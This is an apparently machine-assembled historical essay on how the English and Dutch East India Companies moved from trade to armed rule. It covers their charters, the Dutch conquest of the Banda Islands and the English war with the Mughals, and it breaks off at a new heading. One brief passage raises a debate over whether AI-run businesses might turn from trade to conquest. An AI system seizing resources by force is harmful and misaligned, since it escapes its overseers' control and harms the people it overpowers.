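# How chartered trading companies turned from commerce to conquest, and what their history suggests about AI-run enterprises

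## What a chartered trading company was

A chartered company was a business that a monarch or parliament created by a formal grant, called a charter. The charter usually gave the members a monopoly of their country's trade with a distant region, along with some powers of government there. The two largest were the English East India Company (the English company), which Queen Elizabeth I chartered on 31 December 1600, and the Dutch East India Company (the Dutch company, or VOC), which the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, chartered on 20 March 1602. They bought pepper and other spices, silk and cotton cloth in Asia and sold them in Europe.

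Both companies ended up governing. By the late eighteenth century, the Dutch company's governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands, according to *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020). The English company came to rule about a fifth of the world's population. In *Government of India*, a speech to the House of Commons in July 1833, the politician and historian Thomas Babington Macaulay called it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders, on paper no better suited to empire than a London tailors' guild, had charge of more subjects, more revenue and a larger army than the British government managed directly. Adam Smith called the arrangement a "strange absurdity", as quoted in *The Company-State* (Stern, 2011).

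### Why states did not trade for themselves

Portugal had tried running its Asian trade as a royal business, with the king's ships carrying cargoes that the king's men had bought. According to Phillips and Sharman, officials served three-year terms, had no stake in the crown's revenue, and spent much of their time taking it for themselves. The king still had to pay for defence, so his forces went short. They quote the historian George Winius, who remarked that "nearly everybody was making money out of India" except the king.

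England and the Dutch Republic could not do better. Governments of the period struggled to collect taxes in their own provinces, and England had no permanent public debt until 1694. A voyage to Asia tied up money for well over a year, and the ship might never come back. Merchants also needed armed protection because pirates, European rivals and local rulers preyed on them. The companies kept their own armed forces, which Phillips and Sharman judge to have been cheaper and more reliable than the protection unarmed merchants could buy.

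In return for all this, the state granted the company a monopoly. This cost the treasury nothing, and it assured the investors who paid for ships and cannon that no fellow countryman could arrive later, without those expenses, and undercut them.

The two states differed in how much they wanted the bargain. In London, the merchants sought it. ibiblio's *The Constitution of the First English East India Company* recounts that 101 of them pledged £30,133 in September 1599 and petitioned the queen. Her Privy Council turned them down because it was trying to make peace with Spain and did not want a new quarrel. The peace talks failed, the merchants tried again a year later, and by the time their fleet sailed they had raised £68,373. They spent £3,700 of it on their flagship, a 600-ton warship that the Earl of Cumberland had built to raid Spanish shipping. The *Susan*, an ordinary trading vessel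 in the same fleet, cost less than half as much.

In the Netherlands, the push for a single company came from the government. Merchants in several Dutch cities had sent 80 ships to Asia in the seven years from 1595, competing with one another, and the States General pressed them to merge into one firm. The economic historians Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2012) argue in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* that political priorities outweighed commercial ones in its charter. The Republic was at war with Spain, whose king also ruled Portugal, and wanted a company strong enough to fight both countries in Asia.

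Rulers who tried to raise money from merchants without giving up control mostly failed. French kings promised investors in several companies a secure monopoly, safe capital and a say in management, then broke all of these promises. The shares became so unattractive that the crown let nobles pay off their fines by buying shares.

### What the two charters granted

The English charter survives in a clause-by-clause summary in the state papers, which British History Online reproduces. For the Dutch one there is a full English version by Reynders and Gerritsen (2009), in *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*. Side by side, they look like this:

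| | English charter, 1600 | Dutch charter, 1602 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | 15 years, with 15 more if the trade paid; the crown could end it on two years' notice | 21 years |
| Monopoly | English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, except in ports of friendly Christian rulers | Dutch trade beyond the same two points |
| Penalty for intruders | Loss of ship and cargo, half to the queen and half to the company; prison | Loss of ship and cargo |
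| Forts | No mention | Yes, under contracts with local rulers |
| Soldiers | No mention | Yes, with governors to command the posts |
| Treaties | No mention | Yes, in the name of the States General |
| Courts | By-laws for the company's own people, with fines and prison | Judicial officers at the company's posts |
| War | Armed ships for defence | No clause on declaring war, but rules for sharing out captured ships |

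Accounts of the two companies disagree most about the last row. The ibiblio history credits the Dutch company with the right to make war and peace and to coin money, and *The Rise of the Company-State*, an online comparison of the two foundings, traces its sovereign powers to a single article, the thirty-fifth. In Reynders and Gerritsen's translation, the charter doesn't explicitly mention declaring war or minting coin, but it does provide nearly everything else a war requires. Besides allowing troops and forts, it entitled company men who had been cheated or mistreated abroad to recover their losses "by those means that are most appropriate", which left much to the judgement of the ships' commanders. The Republic already had enemies in Asian waters, so the company probably had little need of a clause for declaring new wars on Europeans.

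Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, dates the English company's right to wage war using the crown's ships to 1600. This seems inconsistent with the summary of the charter, which covers customs duties, silver exports and the election of officers in some detail but does not mention fighting. The closest provision allowed the company to send out six ships and six smaller vessels a year, with guns and ammunition "for their defence". Diplomacy stayed with the queen. In December 1600 the merchants were still planning which letters to the princes of the Indies they would request from her.

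The English company gained similar powers later. Srivastava also records that in 1661 Charles II allowed it to send out warships and men, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christians. The same charter, as reprinted in *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History*, gave its governors authority to judge everyone who "shall live under them". The king gave the company Bombay with full sovereignty in 1669, and it gained the right to mint money in 1677.

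The Dutch state also kept more control over its company than the English crown did. Governors and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company. The company had to submit its appointments for approval, and fleet commanders had to deliver written reports when they came home. In return for the licence, the company owed the state 25,000 guilders, which the States General invested in the venture at the same risk as any other investor. But the government could not use the company's ships or cannon without the company's consent.

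### Shareholders at home, factories abroad

In 1599 the London merchants said they were pooling money because a trade so remote "cannot be traded but in a joint and a united stock". In a joint-stock company, many people put money into a common fund, professional managers spend it, and the investors share the profit in proportion to what they put in. The Dutch company let any resident of the Republic invest any amount, and it raised 6.4 million guilders. That was around eight times what the English had raised, though this overstates the difference a little, since the English money was for one voyage and the Dutch money was for ten years.

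Neither fund was permanent at first. The English raised a fresh subscription for each voyage. The Dutch directors planned a chain of expeditions, each paying for the next, and a full liquidation after ten years. Gelderblom and colleagues show that this plan soon broke down. The directors spent heavily on soldiers, forts and cannon, partly to gain a foothold and partly to please the States General, and they ordered nine ships from the first three fleets to stay in Asia. The money spent on forts bought no pepper to sell at home. By 1606 the chamber in Zeeland, one of the company's six regional branches, could pay for its part of the next fleet only with help from a 300,000-guilder subsidy that the provincial government had meant for fortifications and a garrison.

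In 1612 the Dutch company made its capital permanent instead of winding up. Shareholders who wanted their money back had to find someone to buy their shares. The English company adopted similar features only in the 1650s. On this evidence, the Dutch arrived at permanent capital through repeated attempts to cover cash shortages, caused in good part by military spending, although economists often treat it as a clever design for long-distance trade. Permanent capital let the company maintain a garrison through bad years without asking investors to subscribe again.

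A small group of directors in Europe controlled each company. The Dutch company had a central board of seventeen, eight of them from Amsterdam, which decided how many ships to send and where. Each year the members of the English company elected a governor and twenty-four "committees", a word that then meant individual men. In Asia, merchants called factors bought and sold on the company's behalf. They lived and stored their goods in a factory, which was a warehouse with lodgings. Some factories had a wall and guns, and all stood on land where a host ruler allowed the merchants to stay. The English merchants planned for such posts from the start. Their minutes for December 1600 list seven men willing to sail without pay, either to replace factors who dropped out or to stay behind in the Indies and learn the language.

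A one-way passage between Europe and Asia took about five months, so a question from the directors and a factor's answer needed at least ten months at sea, and cargoes and seasonal winds added more. The Dutch ship *Hof van Holland* was exceptionally fast when it came home in April 1605 after 476 days. Ships that left with the early Dutch fleets were away for more than three years on average.

An order from home could therefore arrive long after the events that prompted it. The London managers of the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in North America, acknowledged this when they told their men there, "wee must Leave it to your discretion". This left every company with an agent problem, a gap between what its owners wanted and what the people acting for them did. The English company made its first factors post bonds of between £100 and £500. Later it let employees also trade for themselves,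 a practice known as private trade, hoping that men who were making money would stay loyal. The Hudson's Bay Company used contracts and bonuses, searched its supply ships and opened private letters. Phillips and Sharman think the companies handled the problem better than the Portuguese crown had, but concede that corruption never went away. A disobedient employee meant lost profit for a firm that only bought pepper, but one who also commanded soldiers could start a war that the directors would not learn about until the following year.

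### The company-state

Stern uses the term "company-state" for a chartered company that exercised powers of war, diplomacy and rule. Older histories divided the English company's life into a trading phase and an imperial phase, separated by its victory in Bengal in 1757. *The Company-State* argues that well before then it was a political body that collected taxes, looked after public health, founded colonies and fought. Historians still dispute how peaceful its first century was. Phillips and Sharman apply the term "company-state" to the other large companies too. They stress that these companies were hybrids, owned by investors who wanted dividends but holding powers now associated with governments. They also distinguish company-states from the adventurers who conquered the Americas for Spain. The Spanish crown used the adventurers as a stopgap and later tried to control them, whereas the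 English and Dutch governments let their companies rule for generations.

In a 2021 TLS review of Phillips and Sharman's book on chartered trading companies, the historian David Armitage dates the companies' peak to the 1750s and notes a brief revival in the 1880s, when European states were competing for Africa and the Pacific.

| Company | Dates | Main region | Powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
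| English East India Company | 1600–1874 | India | Trade monopoly at first; armed forces and wider courts from 1661, coinage from 1677 | Came to control most of India; the British government took over its rule in 1858 |
| Dutch East India Company | 1602–c. 1800 | Indonesian archipelago, Ceylon | Forts, troops, treaties and courts from the start | Conquered widely; went bankrupt, and its lands passed to the Dutch state |
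| Hudson's Bay Company | Chartered 1670; governed until 1870 | Northern and western Canada | Forts, courts, armed forces; war on indigenous peoples, but on Europeans only with permission | Traded furs without a war of conquest; gave up its powers and carried on as a business |
| Royal Niger Company | 1886–1900 | Lower Niger, West Africa | Treaties, administration, armed force | Conquered territory; Britain took it over |
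| British South Africa Company | Chartered 1889; governed Southern Rhodesia until 1923 | Present-day Zimbabwe and Zambia | Administration, police, land and mining rights | Conquered territory; lost its powers of government |

Companies with broader charters did not necessarily conquer more. The Hudson's Bay Company's charter allowed it to make war on its suppliers from the start, but it depended on them for furs instead. The English East India Company began with the weakest charter of the five and took the largest empire.

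These companies have recently come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people expect that AI systems running their own businesses would grow rich by trade and stay peaceful, because buying goods would be cheaper than seizing them by force. Others reply that the English East India Company's investors in 1600 had the same reason to prefer trade, but their successors ended up with an army and the tax revenues of Bengal.

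## The Dutch company in the Banda Islands, 1602–1621

The Dutch company conquered the Banda Islands in 1621, after twelve years of trying to make the islanders sell their nutmeg and mace only to it. Banda is a cluster of small islands about 2,000 kilometres east of Java, and in the early seventeenth century nutmeg grew almost nowhere else. Mace is the red covering around the nutmeg seed. Pepper grew in many parts of Asia, so no single buyer could control its supply, but a buyer who controlled Banda would control the world's supply of both nutmeg and mace.

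### Prices and the case for a monopoly

The company's contract of May 1616 listed its buying prices as 100 rials of eight per bahar of mace and 10 per bahar of nutmeg (Van Ittersum, 2016, *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands*). A rial of eight was a Spanish silver coin worth about two and a half guilders, and a bahar was a weight of several hundred pounds.

Selling prices in Europe were much less dependable. In 1615 two English merchants at Banda, George Ball and George Cockayne, complained that mace was flooding the European market and cost no more in England than in Asia. They were haggling at the time and may have exaggerated, but Dutch shareholders seem to have had similar doubts. In 1610 the company offered them a dividend largely in spices, valued at its own official prices, and most refused. Gelderblom and colleagues estimate that by the end of 1612 shareholders had accepted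 only about a quarter of the spices the company owed them. Presumably they didn't expect to sell mace at the official price.

A glut like this made a complete monopoly more attractive. A company that owned the whole crop could hold back stock and keep the European price up. If it owned only most of the crop, the English could sell the rest and undercut it.

Banda had no king who could make such an arrangement with the company. Its villages belonged to two rival confederations, and the *orangkayas*, aristocrats who had grown rich from trade, met on the island of Nera to settle quarrels and negotiate with foreign merchants. Javanese traders brought rice and Indian cloth and left with spices. The islanders played them off against each other with some success, but by the sixteenth century they had given up growing most of their own food. The Portuguese had also traded there, on the same terms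 as the Javanese and without a garrison.

### The first fort

In April 1608 the directors sent new orders to Admiral Pieter Verhoeven (or Verhoef), who was already on his way to Asia with twelve vessels. The directors expected a peace or truce with Spain and wanted treaties and forts in place before then. They told him to build the forts "with the consent of the Indians" and to keep the trade "for ourselves alone".

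The company offered local rulers protection against Spain and Portugal in return for selling it their spice harvests at a fixed price. According to *Treaties, Trade and Violence*, an online account of the Dutch in the region, this was the company's usual method, and it used violence when sellers broke the terms. The sultan of Ternate, north of Banda, was at war with Spain and had good reason to accept. The Bandanese had no Portuguese fort to fear, so the protection was worth much less to them.

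Verhoeven reached Nera in April 1609. Van Ittersum writes that the islanders reluctantly agreed to a fort because they feared he would attack if they refused. Verhoeven landed troops, drove the people of Nera from their homes and started building Castle Nassau. About a month later the islanders invited him to negotiate a treaty and asked him to leave his guard behind. He agreed, and they ambushed and killed him in the jungle along with several members of his council. About forty more Dutchmen died in the following days. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who would later command the conquest, was in the Bandas that year as a junior merchant.

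Verhoeven's successor declared war and by 10 August had a signed treaty. It required the islanders to sell their whole harvest to the company. They could buy rice from Javanese merchants only with the Dutch governor's permission, and only if the merchants anchored under the guns of Castle Nassau and sold the company any spices they had bought. The company also took Nera in "eternal and hereditary possession" as compensation for the murder.

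The treaty named the orangkayas of all the islands as parties, but nobody had signed for Pulo Way or Pulo Run, two outlying islands where many of the company's opponents had taken refuge. Those who did sign had just lost a war, so it's hard to call the arrangement a sale by consent even on Nera.

### Why the islanders kept selling to others

Other buyers would bargain over the price. In 1615, Ball and Cockayne tried to set up a permanent English trading post on Pulo Way so that they could buy gradually and cheaply. The islanders refused. They told the Englishmen to pay a price that left them a profit, load their ship and leave, as the Javanese did. A resident buyer could wait for prices to fall, but a visiting captain had to leave before the wind changed.

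Food mattered at least as much. Pulo Run had almost no fresh water, and nutmeg trees covered most of its farmland. Its people lived on rice from Java and sago from nearer islands. In 1614, when bad winds kept English ships and Javanese junks away, people went hungry. The company's rules for Javanese merchants would have made such shortages more common even if the islanders had obeyed every clause, because the company had too few ships to bring the rice itself.

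The company was also shutting Asian traders out of the Ambon Islands, a few days' sail away, and prices there rose sharply. Artus Gijsels, the deputy governor there, recorded that foreign traders used to sell a *last* of rice, about 1,250 kilograms, for 20 reals or less, while the company charged 50 or 60. Cloth that had cost 10 reals now cost 30 or 40. *Spice War* (Mostert, 2023) quotes his verdict that "God does not bless such usury". Prices probably rose in the same way on Banda. If so, an islander who kept the contract got a fixed price for nutmeg but paid perhaps three times as much for food.

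The Bandanese sellers always had a reason to break the contract. Any merchant who offered 11 rials for a bahar of nutmeg instead of 10, or who brought rice when the Dutch had none, was worth dealing with in secret. The company stood to lose far more from a secret sale than the spices, since a few shiploads in London could bring down its prices across Europe. In an ordinary commercial dispute the buyer might have sued or offered more money, but no court had authority over both sides, and the company had warships. It decided for itself whether the islanders had broken the contract and what they owed, and it took their land as payment.

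James I of England came closest to being a judge, but he didn't help the islanders. At a conference in London in 1613, the English company asked for permission to trade at Banda. James sided with the Dutch negotiators, accepting that their company needed a substantial income from spices to pay for defending the region against Spain and Portugal. The talks were between the two companies and their governments, and the Bandanese had no say in them.

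### From one island to the next

A fort on Nera could not stop the people of Pulo Way from selling to other buyers. In May 1615 Dutch troops landed on Pulo Way, and the islanders drove them off. The company tried again in April 1616 and took the island within a month. At least 400 people tried to flee by boat, and many drowned. A contract of 3 May, which the orangkayas swore to on the Koran, fixed the price of mace at 100 rials and barred them from selling to anyone but the Dutch and from going to sea without the governor's knowledge.

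The company already had trouble finding people to pick nutmeg. Nera had lost much of its population, so in October 1615 the Dutch forcibly moved people there from Siau, an island far to the north. In June 1616, a month after the treaty, men from Pulo Run carried off 84 of them.

That December the leaders of Pulo Run, hoping to escape an exclusive contract with the Dutch, gave their island to James I and promised the English company all the island's spices for ever. Nathaniel Courthope, the English commander, landed cannon and held the island for nearly four years with little help from his company. The Dutch captured the ships that tried to supply him. Van Ittersum reports that Adam Clulow, another historian of the period, stresses how skilfully the Bandanese drew the English in on their side. She accepts that they played the two companies off against each other, but thinks they badly underestimated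 how much force the Dutch would send. Both points seem right, since the islanders did get an ally, but one too weak to save them.

Distance and weather held the company back for a while. In June 1618 it landed 580 soldiers on Great Banda, but they failed to climb to the islanders' mountain defences. Heavy rain and strong winds then prevented an attack on Pulo Run, and disease was killing the garrisons.

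### Coen's argument for war

Coen became the company's director-general in Asia in 1614, in charge of trade and bookkeeping. He had already set out his ideas for the directors in a paper dated 1 January that year, the *Discoers*. According to Mostert, Coen argued that the company would never get a spice monopoly if it depended on local rulers to cooperate. He did not trust them to keep their word, so he thought the company needed enough military power to make them. Gelderblom and colleagues add that he wanted a permanent base in Asia, partly because the English were profiting from Dutch military spending without contributing to it.

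He wanted the States General to supply the forces, but the directors turned the plan down. In November 1615 they adopted a different plan, proposed by the Amsterdam directors. The company would send out much more silver and buy all the spices it could before the English got to them. The directors hoped that the extra sales would pay for Coen's soldiers, who would in turn protect the trade.

Coen also wanted to keep Asian merchants out of the region even when they bought no spices. They sold cloth for cash, which undercut the company's own cloth and drained the islands of coin.

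Several senior colleagues disagreed. Laurens Reael, a lawyer and governor-general from 1616, pointed out to the directors that the English were not forcing anybody to trade with them, so the company could not claim to be defending its allies when it attacked English ships. Steven van der Hagen, the governor of Ambon, warned that people there would much rather do without the Dutch than without the junks. Gijsels thought force was unnecessary. The company's ships were larger than the junks and needed fewer men, and he believed it could have beaten its rivals on cost if it had made friends in the places that grew rice.

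These men were less opposed to conquering Banda than this suggests. Reael was in charge of the failed attacks of 1618, and Gijsels called the Bandanese a "heap of scoundrels" and the war against them "necessary". Van Ittersum argues that historians have exaggerated the quarrel between Reael and Coen, while Mostert thinks it was a real dispute about strategy. Van Ittersum seems to be right that the two men differed little about the aim on Banda itself. They argued mostly over how to treat the rest of the archipelago.

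The directors in Amsterdam, who represented the company's owners, also chose the war themselves, so the conquest can't be blamed on men abroad who exceeded their orders. On 10 December 1615 the directors told the governor-general to secure the spice trade "with armed force", and to see that islanders who sold to foreigners were "rigorously punished". Reael saw the letter fifteen months later, in March 1617, and he and his council resolved to carry it out at once. In October 1617 the directors chose Coen to replace him. They hoped to hear soon that Pulo Run had fallen, and liked Coen's idea of resettling it with Chinese colonists. The agent problem may explain some of the cruelty that followed.

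### The conquest of 1621

Coen captured Jakarta in 1619, renamed it Batavia and made it the base he had asked for. In February 1621 he arrived at Banda with sixteen warships and nearly a thousand soldiers. Courthope had died the previous October, when the Dutch intercepted his boat and he jumped overboard with a bullet in his chest. Pulo Run could no longer hold out, and Coen's troops took Great Banda.

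On Coen's orders the company tried and executed 48 orangkayas. It shipped nearly 800 of their relatives (old men, women and children) to Batavia to work as slaves. Van Ittersum estimates that the islands originally had 15,000 people, of whom about 1,000 remained. The starting figure is rough, and the difference of 14,000 includes people whom the company deported and people who escaped to other islands, as well as the dead. The conquest certainly destroyed Bandanese society, and some writers call this genocide.

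The company divided the farmland of Great Banda into plots called *perken*, as it had on Pulo Way in 1616, and gave them to European tenants, many of them its former soldiers. It brought in enslaved people from all over Asia to do the work, so it no longer needed contracts with people who were free to refuse them. Enslaved people made up about two thirds of the population by 1638 and three quarters, or more than 4,000 people, by the end of the eighteenth century.

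Some Dutchmen were appalled at the time. An account from 1622, which Mostert attributes to Gijsels, criticised the beheading of the orangkayas and warned that the affair could bring the company a lot of bad publicity. The Republic had, after all, spent decades denouncing Spanish cruelty in America. The directors wrote that year that milder means would have been better, but they did not give the land back.

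### What it cost, and who objected

The Dutch government planned for the company's first fleet to attack as well as trade. According to Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2010), in *An Admiralty for Asia*, the fleet carried secret orders for attacks well beyond the two or three forts that the Republic's leading statesman had originally proposed. Its admiral was to open them only after he had passed the Cape of Good Hope. *Towards a new coherent picture of VOC warfare*, an online essay, argues that the company wanted profit rather than conquest and at first tried to coexist with the Portuguese. That is probably true of many of the investors.

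The military effort grew quickly. From August 1606 every large ship had to carry 50 soldiers, and by 1609 the company had 590 of them in seven fortified places, according to *Soldiers*, an essay from the same online project. Gelderblom and colleagues put the cost of war in Asia that year at 420,000 guilders:

| Military cost in Asia, 1609 | Guilders |
|---|---|
| Soldiers | 120,000 |
| Provisions | 100,000 |
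| Sailors | 90,000 |
| Depreciation | 60,000 |
| Fortifications | 50,000 |

Sales barely covered these costs. The States General contributed only 390,000 guilders in tax relief between 1609 and 1612, plus some ships and guns, so shareholders paid most of the bill.

Many of them had expected this. Three directors of an earlier Amsterdam company refused to join the new board because the new company was going to fight. Balthasar de Moucheron left the board in 1603 and Isaac le Maire in 1605, probably because both thought the war was ruining the business. Another large investor, Pieter Lintgens, sold his shares because his Baptist faith forbade him to profit from war. The share price fell from 140 per cent of face value in 1605 to 80 per cent in 1606. Shareholders were especially annoyed that a 1602 expedition, whose investors had been allowed to keep their money separate, was by then paying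 large dividends while the company paid none.

In 1609 le Maire, who still owned 85,000 guilders' worth of shares, sent a long protest to the Republic's highest official. He mainly demanded a narrower monopoly, so that merchants like him could trade in places that the company didn't use. He also complained that the company was piling up debt instead of paying dividends, and that the directors listened to nobody and were enriching themselves. He reckoned that the company had made at most 2.3 million guilders in seven years. That is about 5 per cent a year on a capital of 6.4 million, when lenders could expect 6.25 per cent. The same year he organised a group of traders to sell shares that they did not own, betting that the price would fall. The States General responded by banning the practice.

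Le Maire wanted to compete with the company and stood to gain if its shares fell, but people without those interests agreed with parts of his case. In 1608 one of the company's admirals advised his successor not to combine trade with war, because it could not be done. In 1606 the province of Holland had circulated a draft charter for a West India Company in which shareholders would elect the directors and the accounts would separate trade from warfare. Later drafts dropped the provisions for shareholder representation. Gelderblom and colleagues conclude that the government wanted a military presence in Asia badly enough to overrule the investors who were paying for it.

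The company's spending peaked around the conquest. Between December 1618 and December 1621 it sent 66 ships to Asia, at a cost of almost 17 million guilders including the silver on board. Annual sales had stalled at about 4 million guilders, and unsold stocks were mounting. By March 1623 the company's debts had passed 8 million. Banda accounts for only part of the spending, because the same fleets fought the English and built Batavia. Few of the company's accounts from before 1640 survive, so it is hard to say how long income from nutmeg took to cover the cost of the war, or whether it did.

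Shareholders published angry pamphlets in 1621 and 1622, as the first charter was running out. They wanted the States General to refuse a new charter until the directors had opened the books, and they asked that the largest investors get a vote on new directors. In December 1622 the States General renewed the charter for another 21 years. In return the directors promised to let a committee of shareholders draw up accounts for publication, but they then obstructed the committee's work, with the support of the province of Holland, until it gave up.

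## Trade under stronger states: Mughal India and Japan before 1700

In 1621, the year the Dutch company conquered Banda, the Japanese government forbade it to plunder ships in the seas around Japan. The company had far better warships than the Japanese, but it obeyed the government and traded there for more than two centuries. The English company was in a similar position in India, where the Mughal emperors ruled most of the subcontinent. It fought them once, from 1686 to 1690, and lost.

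### Trading by the emperor's permission

English ships first called at Surat, the main port of western India, in 1608, and soon beat the Portuguese in two sea battles nearby. On land, the company depended on the emperor's goodwill. From 1615 to 1618 it paid for an ambassador, Sir Thomas Roe, at the court of the emperor Jahangir. In a letter to James I that Fordham University reproduces, Jahangir wrote that he had ordered all his ports to receive English merchants "as the subjects of my friend".

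Roe advised the company to keep things that way. "A war and traffic are incompatible," he wrote in 1616. He thought the Portuguese had not made a profit in Asia since they began paying for garrisons, and that the Dutch were repeating the mistake. *A History of British India* (Hunter, 1900) shows that the directors in London followed this advice for seventy years, even where no emperor protected them.

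Madras was one of these. It lay on the south-east coast, outside the Mughal empire, and in the 1640s the company's men there accepted a local rajah's invitation to build a fort. The directors were angry, especially when the rajah broke his promise to pay for it, and they later put one of their employees on trial for building it. The fort gave the English little power over their neighbours. In 1652 fighting between two groups of castes stopped the town's trade, and the English president locked up the ringleaders. The local nawab, or governor, told him to release them. History Today's *The East India Company Before Empire* quotes the president's letter home, where he explained that he had barely 26 soldiers and could not "withstand theire power".

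Charles II had acquired Bombay from Portugal as part of his wife's dowry, and he let the company have it for £10 a year because he found it expensive. The directors at first refused to send engineers to fortify it. Later they let two hostile Indian fleets use the harbour rather than risk a fight. In April 1681 they told the Bombay council that all war was "contrary to our constitution as well as our interest" and that they could not repeat this too often.

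### How the directors changed their minds

Sir Josiah Child was governor of the company when it sent that letter, and he later became the chief promoter of the war. He had made his money supplying the navy with beer and masts. Bruce Lenman, in History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*, records that by the end of 1675 Child was the company's largest investor, with £12,000 of a total stock of about £370,000. Charles II disliked him until 1682, when Child persuaded the shareholders to give the king 10,000 guineas. The next king, James II, held a good deal of the company's stock and readily approved an armed expedition.

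Conditions in India had also changed. The emperor Aurangzeb was busy with wars in the south, and the armies of the Marathas, a Hindu power in the west, had raided Surat in 1664 and again a few years later. Gerald Aungier, who governed Bombay from 1669 to 1677, warned the directors that they would now have to trade "with your sword in your hands".

The worst quarrels were in Bengal, the richest province for European trade. The English claimed that paying 3,000 rupees a year exempted them from customs there, but the officials of the nawab, Shaista Khan, kept asking for more. Unlicensed English merchants, known as interlopers, weakened the company's bargaining position. Thomas Pitt, the boldest of them, bought official protection and paraded his own red-coated guards in front of the company's factory at Hugli. As long as Bengal's officials could sell to Pitt, the company gained little by threatening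 to leave.

Historians disagree about how badly the English were treated. Hunter, who had spent his career in the British administration of India, thought that Shaista Khan oppressed them "without mercy" and that the company fought to survive. Lenman accepts that some of the demands were excessive but says the English resented every payment, fair or not. Lenman's view fits the figures better. In 1686 the Bengal factories claimed losses of 6,625,000 rupees, or about £700,000. That is nearly twice the company's stock in 1675, and even Hunter concedes that the factories padded the list.

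The company's men in Bengal seem to have wanted war before the directors did. An unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare quotes William Hedges, their chief in the early 1680s, urging London to "resolve to quarrel with these people". The directors worried about the cost and suggested a parade of soldiers with drums and flags instead. In 1684 they still described their business as "only trade and security, not conquest", although they wanted forts to protect their goods. On 14 January 1686 a secret committee that included Child gave way. It wrote that Mughal officials would go on "trampling upon us" until the English made them feel English power.

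### What the expedition was for

The directors sent six companies of infantry and a fleet, which Hunter and Lenman put at ten ships and Jon Wilson, in History Today's *India versus the East India Company*, puts at nineteen. The force's orders, as Hunter summarises them, were to pick up the company's people in Bengal, seize Mughal shipping, capture and fortify the port of Chittagong, and set up a mint there. It was then to go up the Ganges to the nawab's capital at Dacca and force him to sign a treaty. Other ships were to cut off Indian shipping on the west coast and declare war on the emperor. The directors also wanted revenge on the king of Siam, whom they accused of wronging the company, and hoped to drive the Portuguese out of places near Bombay.

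In other words, they wanted a port they could defend and a treaty that left their trade alone. They knew very little about how to get either. They believed that Chittagong was on the Ganges, when it actually stands on a much smaller river far to the east. The troops sailed with no officer above the rank of lieutenant, because the directors had reserved the senior commands for merchants in Bengal. Three ships sank or went missing on the way out. Hunter gives these figures for the main encounters in Bengal:

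| Place | English | Mughal |
|---|---|---|
| Hugli, October 1686 | Fewer than 400 men | 3,300 in the town; the nawab could raise 40,000 |
| Hijili, spring 1687 | About 400 men | 12,000 |
| Chittagong, January 1689 | About 300 soldiers in some fifteen vessels | 10,000 |

Aurangzeb himself had at least 100,000 men in the field elsewhere.

### The war in Bengal

The fighting began by accident on 28 October 1686, when Mughal troops attacked three English soldiers who had gone out to buy food in Hugli. Job Charnock, the company's chief there, won the battle that followed but knew he could not hold a town so far from his larger ships. In December he moved 27 miles downriver to the village of Sutanati. Within weeks an agent of the nawab had signed twelve articles confirming that the English could trade free of customs, but in February the nawab sent an army instead.

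Charnock fled to Hijili, a malarial island near the sea, where he buried 200 men in three months. Another hundred were sick or wounded, and only about a hundred could still fight when seventy fresh men arrived by ship. Charnock marched them about with trumpets and banners until the Mughal general took them for a new army and offered terms.

Lenman attributes the English failure on land mostly to equipment. The nawab's army depended on cavalry. The English lacked light field guns and usable bayonets, their muskets were slow to load, and they had too few pikemen to protect the musketeers while they reloaded. They did better at sea, where their blockade deprived the nawab of customs revenue. By 1688 Charnock was slowly negotiating his way back into trade.

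The directors complained of Charnock's "sheepish" behaviour and, according to Weapons and Warfare, told him that when the honour of king and country was at stake "we scorn more petty considerations" such as getting back to business. They sent out Captain William Heath, who took everyone on board against Charnock's wishes, burned the port of Balasore, inspected the defences of Chittagong and retreated to Madras, leaving several of the company's agents in Mughal prisons. The directors had at first been more reluctant to fight than their men in Asia, but two years into the war they were keener than Charnock, who was doing the fighting.

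### The siege of Bombay and the pardon

On the west coast the company's commander was Sir John Child, no relation of Josiah. The governor of Surat had tried to raise customs duties to 4 per cent. Child moved to Bombay in 1687 and began to capture Mughal ships, which interfered with the pilgrim traffic from Surat to Mecca. Aurangzeb had taken little notice of the fighting in Bengal, but he was pious and cared a great deal about the pilgrims. His officers arrested the English merchants at Surat. Child boasted that if the Mughal admiral came to Bombay he would "blow him off again with the wind of his Bum".

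The admiral, Sidi Yaqut Khan, landed early in 1689 with 20,000 men according to Lenman, or 14,000 according to Epoch Magazine. He soon drove the English into Bombay Castle and bombarded it with stone cannonballs from a hill overlooking it. The castle was weak because Child had saved money on the walls. Farooqui, in *When Mughals stopped East India Company's Chittagong invasion, siege on Bombay*, notes that many of the company's soldiers went over to the besiegers. By Lenman's figures, 116 men ran away and 104 died in the fighting. The siege lasted about sixteen months. Hunt and Stern (2016), in *The English East India Company at the Height of Mughal Expansion*, describe the island as almost totally devastated.

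In December 1689 Child asked for peace. Aurangzeb's decree of 27 February 1690 recorded that the English had made "a most humble submissive petition" for pardon. They had to return everything they had plundered, pay a fine of 150,000 rupees and promise to behave. "Mr. Child, who did the disgrace" was to leave India, but he had died at Bombay three weeks earlier. In return the company could trade as it had before the war.

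The fine was worth £15,000 to £17,000, under 5 per cent of the company's stock in 1675 and not vastly more than Josiah Child's present to Charles II, though Farooqui calls it huge. The company lost far more from the war itself, and news of its humiliation reached London just when Parliament was considering whether to replace the company.

Aurangzeb could have expelled the English. Jon Wilson thinks he let them stay because their ships might be useful to him. Hunter stresses that the English could still threaten the sea route to Mecca. If either is right, the company owed its pardon to its naval power, the only kind of force in which it was stronger than the Mughals.

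Charnock returned to Sutanati in August 1690 with thirty soldiers. The new nawab confirmed the old payment of 3,000 rupees a year in place of customs, which was roughly what the company had always claimed. Charnock's colleagues wanted to return to their houses in Hugli, but he insisted on staying where swamps protected him on one side and English ships could reach him on the other. The settlement grew into Calcutta and had a fort by the end of the decade, so the company did get a defensible base in Bengal, but it got it by permission.

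### The Dutch become vassals in Japan

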